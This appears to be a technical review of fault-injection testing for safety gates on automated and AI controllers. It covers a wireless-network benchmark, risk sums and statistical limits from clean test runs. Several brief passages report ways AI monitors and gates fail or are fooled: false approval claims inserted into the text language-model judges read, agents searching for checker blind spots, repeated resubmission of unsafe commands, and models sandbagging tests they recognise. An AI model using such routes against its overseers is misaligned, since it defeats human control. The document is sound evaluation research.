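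The rates in the invented table at the start of this section have the same limitation. With the gate on, the unsafe commit rate is 1% for policy A and 2% for policy B, but it might be 10% for a policy C that proposed the shutdowns the gate misjudges. Wan and colleagues make the related point that statistical guarantees calibrated on one policy's normal operation do not automatically carry over to other policies. Testing a few more policies can expose a weak gate but cannot establish that the gate is safe with every policy.

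A better test of the gate alone bypasses the policy. After injecting a fault, the tester can submit a proposal to switch off each server in the room and compare the gate's decisions with the ground truth. The gate fails if it would allow any busy server to be switched off, even if no current policy would propose it.

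## One benchmark examined: a controller for wireless networks

Liu and colleagues' wireless benchmark can inject stale state, conflict and verifier faults. It tests Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation (PRGA), a safety gate they designed for a mobile network's control loop. They published a first version in May 2026 and a heavily revised one in October. The versions differ in which faults they inject and what they compare PRGA with. Only a few of their experiments measure whether the gate stops unsafe actions.

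### Putting a cell to sleep, protecting a slice

In the energy-saving task, the policy proposes commands such as putting a radio cell to sleep, lowering its power or redirecting its traffic. A command is unsafe if it would push the serving cell above its capacity and breach the service level promised to users. The second task concerns slices, which are shares of the network set aside for particular groups of users. Each slice has a contract for minimum performance. The policy proposes giving a slice more priority or capacity, and the command is unsafe if any slice would then fall below its minimum more often than its contract allows.

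Both tasks involve slow decisions. *AgentRAN* (2025), a design for AI agents that run open radio networks, distinguishes between policy decisions that take more than a second, control that takes 10 milliseconds to a second, and real-time control that takes less than 10 milliseconds. PRGA is meant for the slowest of these. In the first version's main runs, it took about 1.3 to 1.4 seconds on average to admit an action, while an executor without its checks took 10 milliseconds.

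PRGA has three possible decisions: commit, gate and reject. To "gate" a command means to hold it until more evidence arrives, so "hold" is the clearer word here. The first version gives these rules, with the limits for slices in brackets:

1. PRGA rejects a command that is malformed or expired, or whose underlying reading is more than 30 seconds old (10 seconds). It also rejects a reversible command that lacks a valid way of undoing it, and any command with a risk score of at least 0.80 (0.75).
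2. It holds a command if the policy's own risk estimate differs from PRGA's by more than 0.15, if the policy asks for a closer check, or if another active command overlaps with it.
3. It commits a remaining command if the risk score is at most 0.30 (0.25) and no precondition is outstanding. It holds all others.

The risk score is a weighted sum:

r = 0.3φ + 0.3σ + 0.2c + 0.2n

The first term, φ, depends only on the type of command and is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The other three range from 0 to 1 and measure the age of the reading relative to the limit (σ), the number of overlapping commands relative to a maximum (c) and the share of capacity in use (n). Putting a cell to sleep is a medium-risk command, so φ is 0.5. If the reading is 15 seconds old, the number of overlapping commands is half the maximum and half the cell's capacity is in use, the other terms are also 0.5. The score is then 0.5, and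 PRGA holds the command. Moving capacity between slices has a φ of 0.8, which adds 0.24 to the score. The other terms can add only 0.01 before the score reaches the slice limit for committing, so PRGA holds these commands almost every time.

If enough time and bandwidth remain, PRGA fetches evidence for a held command and asks two verifiers. It lets the command go ahead if both approve, rejects it if either vetoes it, and refers any other outcome to a person. If time or bandwidth is short, PRGA rejects most held commands. It can still let a reversible command go ahead without verifiers if it held the command only for its middling score, that score is at most 0.50 (0.40), and no precondition is outstanding.

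PRGA therefore fails closed for known conflicts and fails open for mild, reversible commands. It rarely failed open in the main runs, which had 10,000 decisions per task. In the energy-saving task, time or bandwidth ran short in about 9.4% of decisions, but none of these ended in a commit. In the slice task, time or bandwidth ran short in fewer than 1% of decisions, and two of these ended in a commit. Two cases are too few to show whether failing open is safe.

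The first version also assumed that the network doesn't change while PRGA is making a decision. Liu and colleagues explicitly left rechecking out of scope, so that version could not test the gap between check and use. The revision added a release check, which makes the version comparison described earlier and confirms that the command's reservation is still valid. The revision also limits how many times a command can return for evaluation, and allows each return only if the system has recorded some progress since the last evaluation. This addresses the problem of a policy resubmitting the same unsafe command until the gate makes a mistake.

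### Streams, conflicts and stale readings

The harness is a Python program that generates daily traffic patterns, competing commands and tight deadlines, and presents one proposed command at each step. Every executor in a comparison receives the same stream for a given random seed, so the runs are paired. The researchers took the parameters from telecommunications standards documents but did not validate the load model against an external one. They make no claim about safety in a live network and do not cover attackers beyond the faults they inject.

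The first version had four injectors, for stale state, conflicts, verifier faults and shortened deadlines. Its largest fault campaign used only the stale-state injector. Liu and colleagues made the reading too old in all 5,000 decisions for each task, and PRGA rejected every command. An executor with a single risk threshold rejected 29.8% of commands in the energy-saving task and 32.9% in the slice task. An executor with no defence against stale readings rejected 0.04% and 4.36%, respectively.

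PRGA scored 100% because every injected reading exceeded the age limit, and its rules reject all such readings. The researchers therefore describe the campaign as a check that they implemented the rule correctly. The campaign included no readings that were within the limit but already outdated, such as one taken five seconds before a surge in traffic. It also included no fresh readings, so a gate that rejected everything would have scored 100% too.

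A broader sweep varied staleness, conflicts, deadlines, verifier faults and other conditions in 22 combinations per task. The analysis covered response time and data traffic. PRGA's speed advantage over a variant with a simpler risk threshold shrank under stress. For energy saving, it fell from 10.2% in the benign setting to 5.1% in the most severe one. Liu and colleagues repeated three of the stressed settings at full size, but none of them involved a verifier fault alone. The first version therefore included a verifier-fault injector but no result on how many unsafe actions such a fault lets through.

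In the revision, verifier faults occur only in some blocks, so a reader can compare blocks with and without them. Every stream contains competing commands, so if an executor has a high unsafe-commit rate, a reader can't tell from the streams alone how much of it these conflicts cause.

### A vote drawn from a score

The first version describes what each verifier is supposed to check. For energy saving, one vetoes a command that would push a cell's load past a safety margin, and the other vetoes a command whose predicted effect on service is too large. The revised harness simulates each vote as a random draw instead:

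P(veto) = 0.05 + 0.3 × risk score + 0.2 × load

The earlier command has a risk score of 0.5 and the cell is half full, so each verifier vetoes it with probability 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.30. If the two draws are independent, both verifiers approve with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Suppose two such commands have the same score and load, but one is safe and the other would overload a neighbouring cell for a reason the score does not capture. Both have a 49% chance of approval, because the formula does not include whether a command is safe. Like a gate with a frozen status feed, the verifiers lack the information they need to tell the two commands apart.

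The votes may still be somewhat better than chance, because heavy network load probably makes unsafe commands more likely, but the effect is weak. With the score held at 0.5, both verifiers approve a command 61% of the time at 10% load and 38% of the time at 90% load. Under the first version's limits, the riskiest energy-saving command that can reach the verifiers has a score just under 0.80, and both would approve it 26% of the time even on a full cell. At least one verifier still vetoes a command with no measured risk on an empty cell 9.75% of the time.

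Such votes can test whether a single veto blocks the command, whether the gate counts a missing vote as approval, and how much time verification takes and how much it reduces yield. They cannot test how well verifiers detect unsafe commands, because the simulated verifiers don't examine the command.

Because the benchmark's healthy verifiers already approve so many unsafe commands, it can also understate the damage done by a broken one. In the example above, if an injected fault makes one of the two verifiers approve everything, the chance that an unsafe command gets past both rises from 49% to 70%, a factor of 1.4. If each verifier normally caught 90% of unsafe commands, with independent errors, the same fault would raise the chance from 1% to 10%.

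A better simulation would base each vote on whether the command is actually safe, for example with a 90% chance of a veto if it is unsafe and a 10% chance if it is safe. The tester could then vary both rates and add a shared cause of error. The current formula links the two votes only through the score and the load.

### The first version's comparisons

In May, Liu and colleagues compared PRGA mostly with variants of itself. One variant was built to make the same decisions as PRGA but always fetched all the evidence. PRGA was 23% to 27% faster than this variant and used 53% to 54% less data per committed command. Most of the data saving came from an audit record that the variant had to send in advance. Without that record, the saving was about 10% in the energy-saving task and 8% in the slice task. The two systems necessarily had identical unsafe rates, so the researchers point out that this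 result is not evidence of safety.

A second variant replaced PRGA's risk score with one that depended only on the type of command. In the energy-saving task, 2.98% of the commands PRGA committed were unsafe, compared with 2.92% for the variant. In the slice task, the shares were 3.21% and 3.25%. The more detailed score therefore did not measurably improve safety, although PRGA's safe-commit yield was two to three points higher.

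The comparison with the two simplest executors is more revealing, but it requires a common denominator. The first version reports unsafe actions as a share of committed commands, while the revision reports them as a share of all decisions or proposals. The last column of this table converts the first version's energy-saving results to the revision's denominator.

| Executor | Commands carried out | Unsafe, of those carried out | Unsafe, of all proposed |
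|---|---|---|---|
| PRGA | 48% | 2.98% | 1.4% |
| Single risk threshold | 69% | 2.56% | 1.8% |
| No evidence and no staleness check | Almost 100% | 3.18% | 3.2% |

PRGA cuts unsafe commands from 3.2% of all proposals to 1.4%, but it also blocks 52% of the proposals. Blocking 52% at random would cut unsafe commands to 1.5%, so nearly all of the reduction could come from acting less often rather than from PRGA's choice of which commands to block. On the slice task, the unsafe rate is 1.4% with either PRGA or random blocking.

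Liu and colleagues warn against comparing PRGA's unsafe rate directly with those of the two simple executors, because simpler rules let through a different mix of commands. This objection is fair for the single-threshold executor but weaker for the one in the bottom row, which lets through nearly every command, so its unsafe rate is close to the rate among all proposals. These were ordinary runs. PRGA may select better when faults are frequent, but the first version gives no unsafe-commit rates for those conditions.

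Removing the verifiers did not change the unsafe share in the energy-saving task and raised it by about 1.5 points in the slice task. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra evidence is useful in some settings, especially where several slices must share capacity.

The first version also replayed proposals from language models, using a recorded run based on a DeepSeek model and, in further checks, four shorter recordings. The software between the models and the gate translated every proposal into the same command, a reallocation of capacity between slices, so the replays didn't really test the gate with several policies. All four shorter recordings therefore gave identical results, including an unsafe share of 2.91%. The researchers present the replays as a compatibility check and don't claim that PRGA works equally well with different policies.

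### Six reference executors under a 5% cap

The revision replaced most of these internal comparisons with six reference executors and tuned them to a common limit of 5% unsafe commits. Several follow published designs:

- One audits each command against a formal contract before it takes effect. The original is a system by Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, who report that it eliminated the harmful executions they saw when commands went directly to the network.
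- One follows the Simplex architecture.
- One checks only for conflicts, as in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023), which tracks the control messages of all the programs on a radio controller.
- One is a shield, a component that blocks any action that a model of the environment marks as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the idea for learned controllers.

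These designs leave many design choices to whoever rebuilds them. The conflict framework does not restrict how to resolve a conflict once the controller has found it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the rule for switching controllers must be designed for each use case. A weak result for one of the reference executors may therefore be due more to the rebuilt version than to the original idea.

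In the energy-saving task, the simpler shield scores better than PRGA, so PRGA's additional evidence and verifiers bring no net benefit in this task under this limit. Part of the reason may be that the simulated votes block some safe commands at random and are only weakly related to actual danger, so an executor that relies on them loses yield and gains little safety. The researchers deserve credit for including this comparison, since they could easily have chosen only methods that PRGA beats.

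Shielding may also be easier in a benchmark than in a real network. According to the 2017 paper, its main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. In a simulator, the tester wrote the rules that make an action unsafe, and so can give the shield a good approximation of them. The operator of a real network has to build that model from measurements, and the network changes over time.

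In the slice task, the executors with the best scores almost never act. Their ranking is nearly useless to an operator, because a controller that leaves the slices alone does not protect them when demand shifts. The cap does little to prevent this. If the cap counts unsafe commits as a share of all proposals, an executor that commits only 2% of proposals stays under the 5% cap even if every commit is unsafe. Also requiring a minimum safe-commit yield would exclude such executors, much as Spivey and Huang refuse to score a model when almost none of its outputs pass the gate.

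A cap also has to be strict enough for the stream. On the first version's ordinary streams, the executor without evidence or a staleness check had an unsafe-commit rate of about 3.2% for energy saving and 3.3% for slices, so it would have met a 5% cap without any tuning. The revised streams may well contain more unsafe proposals. The first figure to look for is the unsafe-commit rate of an executor that approves everything, because it shows how much the gate must reduce unsafe commits to meet the cap.

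### Release checks and reservations in a radio emulator

The revision's evidence about the release check comes from outside the simulated votes. Liu and colleagues report that the executor refused all 13 commands in their release-check trials. This is a small sample, because a check that missed a fifth of outdated approvals would still refuse 13 in a row about 5% of the time. But comparing versions doesn't involve chance the way a language model's judgement does, so the trials are reasonable evidence that the researchers connected the check correctly and that it refuses the kind of change they tried. They don't show how the check performs when the harmful change affects something without a version number.

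Two further experiments used OpenAirInterface, open-source software that can emulate a mobile network without radio hardware. Both concern commands that conflict or go out of date, but they address different questions.

| | Reservation experiment | Resend experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The reservation guard is on or off | The sender resends immediately after a refusal, or doesn't |
| What stays the same | Everything else | The release check, which is on throughout |
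| Result | 66 windows with a violation without the guard, none with it | 77.3% of commands on time without resending, 89.9% with it |
| Cost | Fewer completed requests | Somewhat more commands sent |

The reservation experiment tests a safety mechanism, called the guard, in 72 pairs of runs that differ only in the guard. With the guard, the number of time windows with a violation fell from 66 to none. This drop is much too large to be chance, and the guard is the only systematic explanation for it. The guard also reduced the number of completed requests, so some violations may have disappeared because there was less activity. That could explain a modest decline, but hardly the disappearance of every violation unless very few requests were left.

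This is the clearest evidence in either version that a component of PRGA prevents harm. It concerns conflict and does not involve the risk score or the verifiers. An operator considering the guard still needs to know how many requests they would lose by using it in a network as busy as their own.

The resend experiment tests recovery after the release check refuses a command because the version has changed. A script immediately sends the command again. Resending cut the share of commands that failed to arrive on time by more than half, from 22.7% to 10.1%. The release check was active in both groups, so it cannot have caused this 12.6-point improvement.

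The delivery rate also doesn't show whether the resent commands were safe. Suppose a cell's version has changed because a neighbouring cell failed and its users moved to this one. If the script just copies the new version number onto the old sleep command, the numbers match and the check passes, although the cell is now needed. If PRGA re-evaluates the command, it might detect the problem. A test of this would mix harmless changes with harmful ones, as Zheng and colleagues did with their database records, and count the harmful commands that get through on the second attempt. A script also can't reproduce the varied responses of a language-model policy.

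The deadlines also need some caution, because OpenAirInterface's *OAI Webinar Series Chapter Four Presentation Slides* (2025) warn that the software's radio simulator does not run in real time and cannot give meaningful real-time throughput results. Both groups in the resend experiment share this limitation, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either percentage. Delivery rates on a live network could be quite different.

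### The quota comparison

The revision's abstract emphasizes the resend experiment and a comparison of ways to allocate a limited evidence budget most. Neither switches a safety check on or off, and the budget comparison doesn't inject stale state or verifier faults.

The budget matters because fetching evidence uses a control channel that all commands share. If PRGA fetches evidence for every held command in order of arrival, it may use up its quota of bytes before the busiest part of the day. Liu and colleagues therefore choose thresholds in advance for different phases of the daily load cycle. During operation, PRGA estimates the current phase and interpolates between these thresholds. Liu and colleagues compare this policy with fetching in order of arrival and with using a single threshold all day, under the same quotas and release checks. Their policy released more valid commands on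 time than the other two, averaged over different starting times and quota levels.

This supports a claim about efficiency on a benign stream with a stable daily cycle. Competing commands occur in every stream, so they were presumably present here too, but only in the background. When readings are fresh and verifiers work, each fetch is likely to be useful. During a verifier outage, PRGA might use its quota on evidence that no verifier evaluates, and a frozen traffic reading could make it estimate the wrong phase of the day and apply the wrong thresholds. The new policy might then lose its advantage or do worse than fetching in order of arrival, which does not depend on the phase. Repeating the comparison on the blocks with verifier faults, and with a frozen traffic reading, would show whether this happens.

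## Which fault classes a safety claim needs, and how far the results carry

Suppose a team has finished testing the gate for server 12 and has to tell the operator what the results mean. "The gate is robust to faults" doesn't help, because it names neither the faults nor a rate, so no observation could refute it. A claim that the operator can check looks more like this:

*When the status feed runs 5 to 60 seconds late, at most 1% of runs end in an unsafe shutdown, with 95% confidence, provided that every shutdown command passes through the gate and the job queue is complete.*

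This claim states the faults, the rate and what it measures, the confidence, and the assumptions. It doesn't cover a two-hour delay, a crashed checker, or a job someone started by hand without entering it in the queue, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Claims and the faults that could refute them

A test supports a claim only if it includes the faults that could make the claim false.

| Claim about the gate | Fault that could refute it | Test that would miss the problem |
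|---|---|---|
| It never acts on an outdated reading | Stale state, including a change after the last check | Delays that end before the last check |
| Two controllers cannot lose a job between them | Conflict, with both commands pending at once | One controller at a time |
| One failed checker cannot cause an unsafe shutdown | Wrong, late and missing answers from the checker | Killing the checker's process |
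| Three checkers make wrong approvals very rare | A common-mode fault | Independent errors in each checker |

A test that leaves out one fault class can miss a failure completely. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) uses a scripted agent that responds to computer incidents by obtaining approval, saving a checkpoint, repairing the system and sending a report. A monitor checked that the steps came in the right order. It also blocked any report that a separate classification step had marked as containing a secret.

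One safety claim is that no secret report gets out. The script tried to send a secret report three times. The first two times, the mark was correct and the monitor blocked the report. The third time, the test supplied a wrong mark, in effect a verifier fault, and the report went out. Without that case, the monitor would have blocked two out of two attempts. Adding a second monitor that read the text itself stopped the third report too, but that monitor only checked for one fixed phrase.

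Some faults also fall outside the stale state, conflict and verifier classes. *WirelessOpsAgent* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate wireless networks, includes readings in the wrong unit or format. The complete agent had an unsafe execution rate of 7.8%. Removing the conflict and freshness checks raised it to 35.5%, and removing the step that converts units and formats raised it to 15.7%. If server 12's power meter switched from watts to kilowatts, the server would look idle when it was busy, and none of the tests in the table would reveal the fault.

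### Adding up the risk

Few teams can test every class equally well, so they need to know which classes matter most. Frequency alone is a poor guide. The share of proposals that end in harm is roughly

R = Σ (o × a × (1 − c) × h)

where the sum runs over the fault classes. For each class, o is how often the fault occurs, a is the chance that it becomes active, c is the coverage, and h is the chance that a fault the mechanism mishandles does harm. The figures below are invented.

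| | Stale reading | Conflict | Checker outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence (o) | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Activation (a) | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Coverage (c) | 99% | 99.5% | 20% |
| Chance of harm (h) | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Lost jobs per million proposals | 20 | 10 | 80 |

Checker outages are a hundred times rarer than stale readings but cause four times as many lost jobs, because this gate mostly fails open. Raising the coverage of stale readings from 99% to 99.9% would save 18 jobs per million proposals. Making the gate fail closed, with 99% coverage during outages, would save 79 but block about 300 more safe shutdowns.

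If some harms are worse than others, the team should also weight each class by the average harm it causes. Suppose a conflict typically destroys a database copy worth 20 ordinary jobs. Conflicts then count as the equivalent of 200 jobs and move to the top of the list. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, similarly sets the protection each hazard needs according to severity, exposure and how well a person could still control the situation (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

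Injection supplies only some of these factors. Occurrence has to come from operating records. Activation depends on the workload, and some tools leave it out of their results. *ProFIPy* (2020), a software fault injector, first runs the program without faults and then injects only at points that the workload reached. This saves time and keeps runs without an active fault out of the coverage estimate, but the tester then has to estimate activation separately.

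Each factor also has to hold under the conditions set by the ones before it. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cites a similar rule from ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262. Under that rule, a risk argument has to account for the link between the driving scenario and the conditions that trigger a hazard, because the two are generally not independent. If the checker tends to fail when the job queue is full, the chance of harm during an outage might be 60% instead of 20%, and outages would lose 240 jobs.

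Coverage can vary widely within one fault class. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) altered parts of a policy in a simulated decision system and counted how often their evaluator detected the change. When the parts were chosen at random, it detected none of 54 faults that affected 15% of a component's normal traffic, 37 of 54 at 50%, and all 54 at 95%. The share of traffic affected predicted detection better than the share of the component altered. Average coverage measured on faults that affect nearly every decision would therefore overstate coverage of faults that affect few.

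Estimates can also shift for reasons that the usual error bars don't cover. *Application-Level Resilience Modeling for HPC Fault Tolerance* (2017) reports that one scientific program produced correct results in 62% of 1,000 injections but in 78% of 6,000. Chance alone would move an estimate from 1,000 independent injections by only about three percentage points either way, so something else probably differed, such as the mix of faults. Repeating the whole campaign can expose such problems. The evaluation of *ZOFI* (2019), another injection tool, repeated its campaign ten times at each of several sizes.

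### When two faults coincide

The sum counts each fault as if it occurred alone. This is harmless if the mechanism handles each fault equally well when the others are present, but not when one fault disables the defence against another.

Suppose the gate catches 99% of stale readings because the checker queries the job queue afresh. The gate loses this protection when the checker is down. If the two faults are independent, 5% of the 500 checker outages per million proposals, or 25, coincide with a stale reading. If one network failure both delays the feed and cuts off the checker, all 500 could coincide with one. The sum therefore needs a separate term for the combined fault, with its own occurrence rate and coverage.

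Ten fault classes have 45 pairs and 120 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Farooqui and Sangchoolie propose using mathematical models of the system to find the critical combinations first. But in their early experiments with a traffic simulator, the number of states grew too large to manage, and attempts to learn a model automatically often failed to finish. A first step that takes less work is to list what each defence relies on and test the pairs in which one fault disables the defence against the other.

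According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 does not explicitly require examining how the risks of unrelated hazards interact or quantifying the system's total risk. But UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

### What zero failures prove

If the true rate of unsafe runs is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are safe is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

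p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Runs, all safe | 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the 13 successful release-check trials by Liu and colleagues, if one treats them as independent random trials.

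The 95% means that across many tests of a fixed size, the limit would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of them. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the formula to audit a detector of AI-written text, points out that the limit gives neither the probability that the true rate is below it nor a prediction that future runs will be clean.

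This holds only if the test size is fixed in advance. If the true unsafe rate is 2%, a single test of 300 runs would come out clean only 0.2% of the time. But a tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 300 clean runs in a row, after about 21,000 runs on average, and could then report a limit of 1%. Restarting is legitimate if the team has changed the gate and reports how many attempts it made.

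Clopper–Pearson limits extend the calculation to tests with failures. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would have a 5% chance of producing the observed number of failures or fewer. For 300 runs, it is 1.6% after one failure, 2.1% after two and 2.6% after three. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for testing learned controllers, notes that the stated confidence holds for any number of runs and any true failure rate.

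But it holds only for independent trials, and steps within the same run are rarely independent. Suppose 300 safe decisions come from 30 runs of ten decisions each, and the injector freezes the feed at the start of every run. All ten decisions in a run then depend on the same frozen reading, so they are closer to one trial than to ten. Counting decisions gives a limit of 1% on the chance that a decision is unsafe, while counting runs gives a limit of 9.5% on the chance that a run contains at least one unsafe decision. *CORE-RL* counts whole episodes for this reason and draws a new starting state and new disturbances for each.

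Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a rough correction for cases in between. Dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ the correlation within it, gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With ten decisions per run and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 decisions are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. Zhu and Chang's experiment shows how much a result can depend on what is counted as an independent unit. They simulated 3,456,000 episodes but based their safety limit of 13.9% on 20 components. Treating 54 combinations of component and demand level as separate units would have lowered the limit to 5.4%, a figure they report only as a description.

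#### Why injection makes small limits affordable

Without fault injection, showing that the rate of unsafe shutdowns is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs with no unsafe shutdowns. Suppose operating records reliably show that a certain fault occurs in 1% of runs, and that unsafe shutdowns happen only when it is present. Then 300 runs with the fault active and no unsafe shutdowns limit the rate under the fault to 1%, and the overall rate to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Fault injection therefore needs a hundredth as many runs, but the result now depends on the fault's occurrence rate and on the assumption that nothing else causes unsafe shutdowns.

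Kaur reaches a related conclusion about evidence, that a clean result supports a safety claim only if an unsafe system would probably have failed the same test. For example, an unsafe system might fail a test campaign 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. Passing one campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts, if prompts expose harm once in 1,000 tries in an unsafe system and once in 2,000 in an acceptable one. Estimating the 90% figure requires a system known to be unsafe, and the deliberately broken gates described earlier can also be used for this.

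Small samples also limit gates that set thresholds from data. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, used a method with a statistical guarantee to calibrate 23 language-model judges to miss at most 5% of violations. Every resulting threshold blocked everything. This may be weak evidence about the judges, because the 35 violations were split in half, and with only 17 or 18 examples the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 5.3%, even for a judge that makes no mistakes.

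#### From one attempt to many

The same clean test record can support very different safety claims, depending on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Suppose the agent fails ten times at each of four stages. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its risk of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 stage attempts. If it keeps its progress, the record supports the same limit for only ten stage attempts.

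For a safety gate, it similarly matters whether a refusal cancels earlier approvals. For example, a shutdown might need approval from two checkers. If one checker's approval stays valid while the policy queries the other again, the policy can collect wrong approvals one at a time. Both checkers have to be wrong on the same attempt if every refusal cancels both approvals.

### From injected faults to real ones

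Every limit so far applies only to the faults in the test. Kaur distinguishes the distribution of cases in the test from the distribution in operation. Without an assumption that links the two, a clean test result places no upper limit on harm in operation, because all the harm could lie in cases that the test almost never draws. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the agent's success rate in the prepared test is at least as high as in real use, whatever has happened before. Their test does not check this assumption.

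A sceptic could object that injected faults may not resemble real ones, and hardware engineers have the same worry. The survey *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024) describes physical injection with particle accelerators as the most widely accepted method, and lists changing memory contents or a simulated design as alternatives.

A gate responds only to what it receives, so it cannot respond differently to an injected "idle" and a real outdated one if both have the same content, timestamp, serial number and timing. This supports relying on the coverage measured for a particular fault, but not on an average over many faults. If most real delays last two seconds and the test used delays of 5 to 60 seconds, the average coverage in the test can be wrong for operation even though every injected delay was realistic. The tester can report coverage separately for each range of delays and weight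 the results by how often each range occurs in the operating records. The estimate still does not cover faults that nobody has recorded.

Simulators raise a different problem because they leave things out. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that got stranded when a concert on another street overloaded the mobile phone network. A simulator without a phone network could not have produced this failure. The scoring can also be too narrow. If a simulator measures safety by counting collisions, a robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation scores as safe, but it may be blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis.

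Simulation is still useful for finding faults, since a failure gives engineers something specific to investigate. A simulation that finds no failures is harder to generalize to real equipment. Engineers can check whether the two agree by repeating a random sample of the simulated runs on real equipment, at least for effects common enough to appear in the sample.

Random faults also don't represent an agent that adapts to its checker, because it can search for cases the checker gets wrong. When Ray added a short false claim of prior approval to the text that 11 language-model judges read, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. Kaur notes that models can also deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

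### Broken parts and parts that are not good enough

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide the risks of road vehicles by cause, with ISO 26262 covering harm from malfunctions. According to Farooqui and Sangchoolie, ISO 26262 recommends fault injection to prove that malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems will not violate the safety requirements. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), which concerns processors for cars, instead describes extensive fault injection as a requirement. It adds that diagnostic coverage, a measure of how well safety mechanisms detect hardware faults, often determines whether a chip reaches the safety level it needs.

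Koopman and Widen criticise this approach's assumption that a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO 21448 was written to address part of this problem. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, either because the specification is incomplete or because the technology has limits. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) gives the example of a front radar that works perfectly but cannot detect a car beyond its range.

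The distinction applies to server 12 as well:

- The status feed freezes, which is a malfunction.
- The feed updates every 30 seconds, as designed, and a job arrives in between. This is a limit of the technology.
- The job queue has no entry for jobs that people start by hand. This is a gap in the specification.

The frozen feed, the 30-second interval and the missing queue entries can each lose the same job, but an injector that only imitates broken components tests only the frozen feed. To test the interval, the tester leaves the feed alone and has jobs arrive at the worst moments between its start and end. The missing queue entries are harder to find because the simulator may lack them too.

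ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. They assess known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that they have to monitor after release whether their estimate was accurate. Fault injection helps most with the known scenarios, but it cannot establish how much risk lies in situations that nobody thought to inject.

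The system must also enforce a claim's limits during operation. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car has to detect when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, since no human driver will do so. If a test covered delays of up to 60 seconds, the gate for server 12 should measure the delay and refuse or escalate if it exceeds that limit.

### Safety cases for AI agents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in such cases by type. Some cover safety only within stated constraints, while others are based on what the system can do. A fault-injection result is empirical evidence for a constrained claim, but it cannot show that an agent is unable to cause harm.

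*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Besides claims and evidence, the case includes warrants (the conditions each step of the argument depends on) and defeaters (findings that would undo a claim). Its conclusion is that a safety case could be made once the specified controls exist and the planned tests meet their objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

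For server 12, one warrant would be that the checker in operation is the same version as the one tested. A defeater would be a record of a shutdown that the gate never approved. Writing these down before the test makes it harder to explain them away later.

Agents make safety claims harder to support because the system keeps changing. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product and a change process run by people, and that AI-mediated systems undermine both assumptions. It recommends tracking the authority people have delegated to the agent, evidence produced by AI tools, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns, and events that invalidate the argument. If someone gives the power controller access to a second server room, the old coverage figure may no longer apply, even if the software is unchanged.

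Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a way to produce such evidence continuously. Their framework records every message and action of a group of agents and checks them against machine-readable rules. It also injects faults where the agents connect to external services, document retrieval and shared memory, and measures how often the system contains the damage. The paper defines the measures but reports no results yet, so how well the framework works is unknown.

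Ray says a report on a gate should at least state the rules the gate enforces, the information it receives, its rates of missed violations and false blocks at the chosen setting, how the developers calibrated it, and whether the agent notices when the gate blocks it. The last item requires repeated runs with and without the gate. In 389 such pairs, an attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 and only with it in five. Ray interprets the five as attacks that the gate's interventions made possible, though some may be due to chance.

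### What a gate can guarantee

Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every unsafe action if four assumptions hold. In the proof, the system starts in a safe state, a blocked action changes nothing, and a released action is safe, so the system is still safe after each step.

| Assumption | How it could fail on server 12 |
|---|---|
| Every action passes through the gate | A maintenance script sends commands straight to the power switch |
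| The gate judges the actual state, and nothing changes before the action takes effect | A job arrives after the last check |
| The gate rejects every unsafe action | The checker wrongly reports "idle" |
| A rejection or a breakdown of the gate stops the action | The gate fails open |

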